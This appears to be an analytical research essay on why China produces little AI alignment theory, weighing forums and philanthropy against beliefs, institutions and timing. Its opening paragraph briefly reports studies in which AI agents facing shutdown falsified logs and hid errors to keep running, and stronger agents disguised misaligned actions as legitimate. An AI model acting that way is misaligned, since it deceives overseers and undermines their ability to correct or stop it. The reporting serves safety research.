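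Most of the other 26 papers test, train, attack or defend models. Several test for behaviour that Western theorists had predicted. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telecoms company China Mobile gave AI agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something harmful. Some agents that recognised they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors to keep running, much as Omohundro's 2008 argument about self-preservation would suggest. The rate of misaligned behaviour exceeded 65% in eight of the ten models tested. A team at Fudan University found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones made their misaligned actions look legitimate.

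The same approach is common outside the sample. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) assesses current models for measurable signs of strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, whereas a Western theorist might write an essay about how each of these could end in catastrophe. Western researchers now do a great deal of such testing too, so the difference is mainly that the West also produces essays of this kind.

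One paper in 29 is about 3%. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. Concordia instead chose papers it found noteworthy, and a few came partly or mainly from researchers in Hong Kong, Singapore or the United States. The worldwide figure of 1.2% for agent foundations also uses a different definition. Still, neither figure is evidence that theory makes up a smaller share of safety papers in China than elsewhere.

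China therefore produces some conceptual alignment theory, but not much. It has especially few detailed arguments about how a capable system would come to escape human control, and few of the long exchanges of criticism that improve such arguments. Chinese researchers more often propose a broad framework, prove something about current models, or test a danger that someone else has described. The second premise holds as a claim that China has produced few such arguments, but it is much weaker as a claim that Chinese safety researchers are unusually reluctant to do theory, since most Western safety researchers do not write any either.

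## Whether similar beliefs and little theory point to the ecosystem

Some of China's leading scientists say they fear losing control of AI, yet the country has produced few detailed arguments about how that would happen. Supporters of the ecosystem hypothesis conclude that differing beliefs do not explain the shortage of theory (step 3 of their argument) and that forums and philanthropy therefore do (step 4). Both steps rest on a comparison between two places, and philosophers worked out long ago how much such a comparison can prove.

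### Two countries and many differences

In *A System of Logic*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill called this kind of reasoning the method of difference. If two cases are alike in every respect except one, and an effect appears in only one of them, that difference must be the cause or a necessary part of it. For example, if a gardener gives two pots the same soil, seeds and light but waters only one, and only that pot sprouts, water must be at least part of the cause.

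Mill thought nobody could use the method on nations. If two countries had the same natural advantages, kind of people and laws, except that one had a protective tariff, and that country was richer, this would prove that tariffs make a country richer. But Mill considered such a pair impossible, because a country's laws grow out of its circumstances and opinions. Two countries that matched in everything else would have the same tariff too. If their tariffs differ, something else must also differ, and that could affect their wealth.

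The effect of philanthropy is also hard to isolate, because China differs from the United States in several other ways. Donors in China rarely support unusual research, partly because the state supervises charities closely. But the state also sets research priorities and decides what AI companies must test. Chinese researchers also started later, work mostly in another language and have weaker chips.

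Step 3 therefore rules out only one of many possible explanations. If researchers in both countries held the same beliefs, beliefs could not explain why one country writes more theory. Reaching step 4 would also require ruling out academic incentives, state priorities, timing and distance from the most advanced models, and nothing in the argument does that.

Step 3 wouldn't make belief unimportant either. If two fields get equal sunshine but unequal rain, the sunshine doesn't explain the difference in their harvests, even though neither field would grow anything without it.

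### An example with invented probabilities

Evidence can still favour one explanation over another without proving it. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate by how much. For each hypothesis, multiply its starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divide by the total for all the hypotheses:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ)

As an illustration, suppose the ecosystem, belief and institutional hypotheses start out equally likely and exactly one is true. The evidence is that prominent Chinese scientists have warned about extreme risk. Under the ecosystem and institutional hypotheses, Chinese researchers are about as worried as Western ones, so suppose the probability of such warnings is 0.8. Under the belief hypothesis, Chinese researchers are less worried, so suppose the probability is 0.4. The equal starting probabilities cancel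 out, so the probability of the ecosystem hypothesis given the warnings is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.4.

| Hypothesis | Chance of warnings | Updated probability | Chance of warnings if eminent signers reveal little | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Belief | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Institutional | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The last two columns allow for the possibility that eminent signers reveal little about ordinary researchers. Even if most Chinese researchers were unworried, a country with tens of thousands of researchers would probably have a few famous exceptions, and the organisers of international meetings would look for them. Raising 0.4 to 0.7 brings the probability of the belief hypothesis back up to about 0.30, slightly below its starting value of one in three.

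No matter how much the warnings count against the belief hypothesis, the other two remain equally likely, because the warnings are just as probable under either one. The survey results, which show no lower estimates of risk among researchers educated in Asia, don't distinguish between those two either.

All three hypotheses were proposed to explain the scarcity of Chinese theory, so they all predict it, and including it does not change the results. If its probability were 0.9 under each hypothesis, every number in the total would be multiplied by 0.9 and their proportions would stay the same.

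Evidence can break the tie between the ecosystem and institutional hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. If a private donor offered salaries to theorists in China, the chance of receiving many good applications might be 0.7 under the ecosystem hypothesis, 0.2 under the belief hypothesis and 0.3 under the institutional one, because academics who need conference papers and official approval might not apply. If many good applications arrived, the probabilities of the three hypotheses would move from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to about 0.64, 0.09 and 0.27. This experiment would do more to distinguish the hypotheses than further joint statements would.

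The calculation also assumes that the three hypotheses compete, when in practice two or all of them could be partly true.

### Worried people and theorists

Step 3 relies mostly on the beliefs of people who would not write alignment theory in any country. An expert can be concerned about AI and know very little alignment theory. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 77% of its 111 experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% of the experts, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea behind Omohundro's 2008 paper that systems with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on.

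Besides believing that AI could be catastrophic, safety researchers tend to strongly disagree that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. On the survey's scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave that statement an average of 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. A computer scientist who believes people can always turn AI off can sincerely support audits and red lines but has little reason to study the shutdown problem. To test the belief hypothesis properly, a survey in China would have to ask about this belief as well as about extinction.

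A supporter of the ecosystem hypothesis could reply that concern without theory isn't peculiar to China. Most of the people invited to take the survey had published at NeurIPS, an international conference. If concern without theory is normal among such people, then a small minority wrote the Western theory, and we need to explain how that minority made a living. Most of the survey's safety researchers had taken part in a fellowship in Cambridge, England, and such programmes are scarce in China.

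This is a reasonable reply, but the survey included only about ten safety researchers, and the fellows among them had probably applied because they were already worried. China could lack such fellowships or people worried enough to apply for them.

### Beliefs that came from the forums

Western forums may have produced both the fear of extinction and the alignment theory, in which case belief and ecosystem are not the separate causes the argument assumes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the field developed and spread its ideas: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The online community-building included web forums and career advice, so a reader could find the argument for extinction risk and a suggested career in the same community.

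Matching people by belief can make the ecosystem look less important than it was, because the ecosystem may have helped form those beliefs. Suppose a student reads LessWrong, becomes afraid of advanced AI and starts writing theory. Comparing this student with an equally frightened student in Beijing counts only the forum's help after the fear began and leaves out its part in causing the fear.

Belief can also create the ecosystem. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the foundation is spending more partly because many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner than they used to, and the head of its AI safety grantmaking has come to agree. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training newcomers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A country whose rich people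 did not share this belief would have less money for theory, even if its scientists were very worried about AI.

Chinese concern has partly foreign origins. Singer and colleagues describe how international statements and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. This history would support the ecosystem hypothesis if Chinese scientists acquired the same beliefs as Western ones, from the same source, but produced little theory without the forums and salaries. But someone who learns of a danger at a summit may hold the belief less firmly than someone who has spent a year arguing about it online.

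The best argument for treating belief as a separate cause is that some of the concern on both sides predates the forums and international meetings that might have created it. Singer and colleagues trace concern among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s, before IDAIS or Bletchley, and Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI before LessWrong existed. But forums and meetings may well have created most of the concern among people who joined later. If they did, the ecosystem often produces theory partly by shaping what researchers believe. The ecosystem hypothesis would then need rewording, because it says that Chinese researchers would write little theory whatever they believed.

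### Motive multiplied by money

A researcher may need both a reason to write theory and a way to earn a living while writing it. Mill warned that his methods were easiest to describe if he pretended each effect had a single cause, but that real effects often result from several causes together.

An invented example illustrates the question of whether worry about AI or funding matters more. Two countries each have 10,000 AI researchers. In the first, 2% are worried enough to write theory and 10% of those can find someone to pay them, which makes 20 theorists. In the second, both figures are 1%, which makes one theorist, 19 fewer than in the first.

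| Change made in the second country | Theorists before | Theorists after |
|---|---|---|
| Worry raised to 2%, pay unchanged | 1 | 2 |
| Then pay raised to 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Pay raised to 10%, worry unchanged | 1 | 10 |
| Then worry raised to 2% | 10 | 20 |

Greater worry adds one theorist if it comes before the rise in pay and ten if it comes after. Both figures are equally correct, so no fixed share of the gap is due to belief. China's shortage may depend on belief and funding the way a rectangle's area depends on its width and height, with no separate part due to each.

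Supporters of the ecosystem hypothesis can answer this objection with the weaker claim that both factors matter but money is the scarcer one in China. This is the case in the example, where extra pay alone adds nine theorists and extra worry alone adds one. The claim would be useful for a donor to know, but it depends on percentages that nobody has measured in China, and swapping them would reverse the advice to donors.

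Neither factor is strictly necessary. Hutter's work on ideal agents grew out of curiosity, and the members of CSAGI began without secure funding. But such people are rare, so multiplying the two factors is still a fair approximation for a whole field.

### Recent worry

Chinese alignment theory could also be scarce because concern about extreme AI risk is new in China. Singer and colleagues report that concern about catastrophic risk first appeared significantly in Chinese policy with the ethical norms of 2021. By 2023 the discussion had widened from current harms to include future systems, and technical safety research had noticeably increased. A student who became interested that year and then started a five-year doctorate would finish in 2028. If this explanation is right, a count made in 2026 is too early to show how much theory the concern will produce.

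The early Western theorists had the easiest problems to themselves, so recent Western funding is a better guide to how quickly theory can grow now. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Funding can grow faster than the supply of experienced researchers, though. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* announced a large new nonprofit for alignment research with an emphasis on theory. Its founders wrote that one of the limits on spending new money was a shortage of experienced researchers to help found organisations. They don't plan to recruit beginners who need a lot of mentoring. If the world's richest safety ecosystem has too few experienced people, a donor in Beijing would presumably find even fewer. Some of the delay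 in China would then come from the time it takes to train researchers, regardless of funding or beliefs.

AI may shorten that delay. Resolution's founders want AI systems to do much of the mathematics and run many of the experiments, while people with good judgement choose the problems. But this makes theory more expensive. The founders initially hoped to raise $100–150 million, and they expect to need a great deal of computing to succeed. They also expect some of the best models to be unavailable to outsiders for long periods. Distance from the frontier was a weak explanation for missing theory when theorists needed only pen and paper, but it could become a stronger one.

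If the delay is the main cause, Chinese theory should grow over the next few years without any new forums or donors. Growth that began only after a large new donor appeared would favour the ecosystem hypothesis.

### Chinese researchers abroad

Mill's objection is weaker when the cases being compared differ in fewer ways, so people who move between the two countries could provide better evidence. For example, two Tsinghua classmates, one now working in Berkeley and the other in Beijing, would have had the same teachers and probably similar early ideas about AI.

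If emigrants like the one in Berkeley wrote theory about as often as their American colleagues, this would be evidence against the belief hypothesis, unless living in Berkeley had changed the beliefs they brought from China. But it would not show whether the ecosystem or institutions made the difference, because anyone who moves to Berkeley gains access to donors and enters another university system at the same time. Comparing the emigrants with each other would be more useful, because those in ordinary university departments have the American academic system without much of the safety ecosystem, while those who join fellowships or safety charities have both.

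In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents educated in Asia, many of them emigrants, do not seem less worried about extreme AI risk than other respondents. This answers only part of the question, because the surveys measure what people believe and not whether they write theory.

Yao's own career is not evidence either way. He left the United States five years before LessWrong started, so nobody can tell what he would have written if he had worked near such a forum.

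### Western academics outside the forums

University researchers produce a lot of safety work without the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed literature, found research on a wide range of risks throughout an AI system's life. The review used this breadth to challenge the common association of AI safety with existential risk, and left forum posts for future research. Its result fits the count of conference papers, which contained little theory.

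Some academics from outside the forums have nevertheless turned to theory. The clearest case is the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers. The third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety systems team to start it. Secret communication once relied on improvised codes that users patched after every break, until cryptographers replaced them with exact definitions and proofs. RESI's founders want to do the same for AI safety by defining safety exactly, developing mechanisms with guarantees, and proving what is impossible.

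Goldwasser may be Yao's closest Western counterpart. Both won the Turing Award, both made fundamental contributions to cryptography, and both regard the lack of guarantees for AI as a serious problem. Goldwasser responded by founding an institute for theory. Yao also leads institutes, so the difference between them cannot be that he is unable to set one up.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the ecosystem hypothesis than it seems, because RESI is very new and has not yet announced who will lead its working groups. A few years ago neither cryptographer had such a programme. Yao or one of his students could still start one, as we would expect if China produces little theory because its scientists became worried only recently.

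These academics' careers also separate forums from philanthropic money, which the ecosystem hypothesis treats together. Goldwasser made her career in universities, and neither she nor Tsimerman needed a forum to become known. But a philanthropist backs Tsimerman's institute, and one also backed Russell's centre at Berkeley. Eminent researchers can apparently do without forums more easily than without philanthropic money. An unknown theorist may still need a forum to attract a donor's attention.

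### Theory that governments pay for

Britain offers a partial test of whether the money has to come from philanthropists. The UK AI Security Institute's £15 million alignment fund, the Alignment Project, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, and by then the fund had grown to £27 million.

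Several of the recipients had secure academic careers in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study how AI systems adapt to their users, and what happens when designers make a system forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results would follow a known probability distribution, which should make them easier to predict. Not all 60 projects are theoretical, but UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists subjects ranging from the most theoretical to the most empirical. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its programme on mathematical guarantees funds work on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification.

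So a state can attract people to alignment theory, and many researchers will apply for funding when it is offered. Both points fit the institutional hypothesis, since the Chinese state could do the same if it made theory a priority. They also fit the funding half of the ecosystem hypothesis. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that only people who already deeply fear AI will do this work, though we can learn little about motives from a grant application.

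But the British fund is only partly a state fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists companies and philanthropic groups among its backers, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The organisers published their research agenda on LessWrong. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, they said they had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates. They knew that community well enough to look for its gaps, so the project drew on the Western ecosystem even where it departed from that ecosystem's priorities.

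Philanthropic spending has also overtaken state spending. When the Alignment Project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The British project's first £15 million, about $20 million, was larger. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on hiring and computing needs, and the foundation will be Resolution's only funder at first.

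Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, and others from its alignment team. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and called the institute his favourite job to date, so the team's departure is not proof that theory needs philanthropy. The institute's plans are a better reason to doubt that state funding will last. In February 2026 the government expected a second round of grants that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

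Comparing the 41 shortlisted applicants who received nothing with the 60 who were funded could come close to isolating the effect of money. Both groups wanted to do alignment research and had passed one round of assessment. Money matters a great deal if most of the unfunded applicants returned to other subjects, but less than the ecosystem hypothesis implies if most did the research anyway. The funded proposals were presumably better on average, so a careful comparison would include only applicants near the borderline, which would leave a small sample. It would also measure the effect of funding only on willing researchers at the institutions that applied, and the effect in Beijing may be very different.

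### Countries with concern but few donors

Another useful test would be a country whose researchers feared extreme risk but had hardly any philanthropic support. If they still wrote plenty of theory, that would show the ecosystem is not necessary for producing it. Such a country is hard to find. Even Canada is not a clear example. It has Yoshua Bengio and a government safety institute that helped fund the Alignment Project, but Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, began with donations from some of the same foundations that pay for safety research in the United States, and it has since won one of the British grants.

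France and India have many good computer scientists and less of this kind of philanthropy, but they are doubtful examples of countries whose researchers worry about extreme AI risk. Singer and colleagues note that when the two countries announced their counterparts to the British safety institute in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. This official silence doesn't prove that their researchers are unworried. Japan and South Korea might be better candidates. Testing them would require surveying their AI researchers and counting their theoretical work by the method used for China.

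Comparing several countries in this way would be what Mill called the indirect method of difference, which he also distrusted. Suppose one country shares America's beliefs and another shares its university system, but neither has its donors, and both produce little theory. The donors then look like the cause of America's larger output. Mill objected that the successful country may combine more advantages than either of the others. America might produce more theory because it has both the beliefs and the universities, even if the donors added nothing.

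A change within one country would be easier to interpret than a comparison of more countries. If a Japanese foundation began funding alignment theory, Japan's universities, language and distance from the most advanced models would stay much the same for the first few years. Researchers could compare how much theory Japan produced before and after the funding began. They would also need to check carefully whether scientists' beliefs had changed, because whatever persuaded the foundation to fund theory might have persuaded the scientists too.
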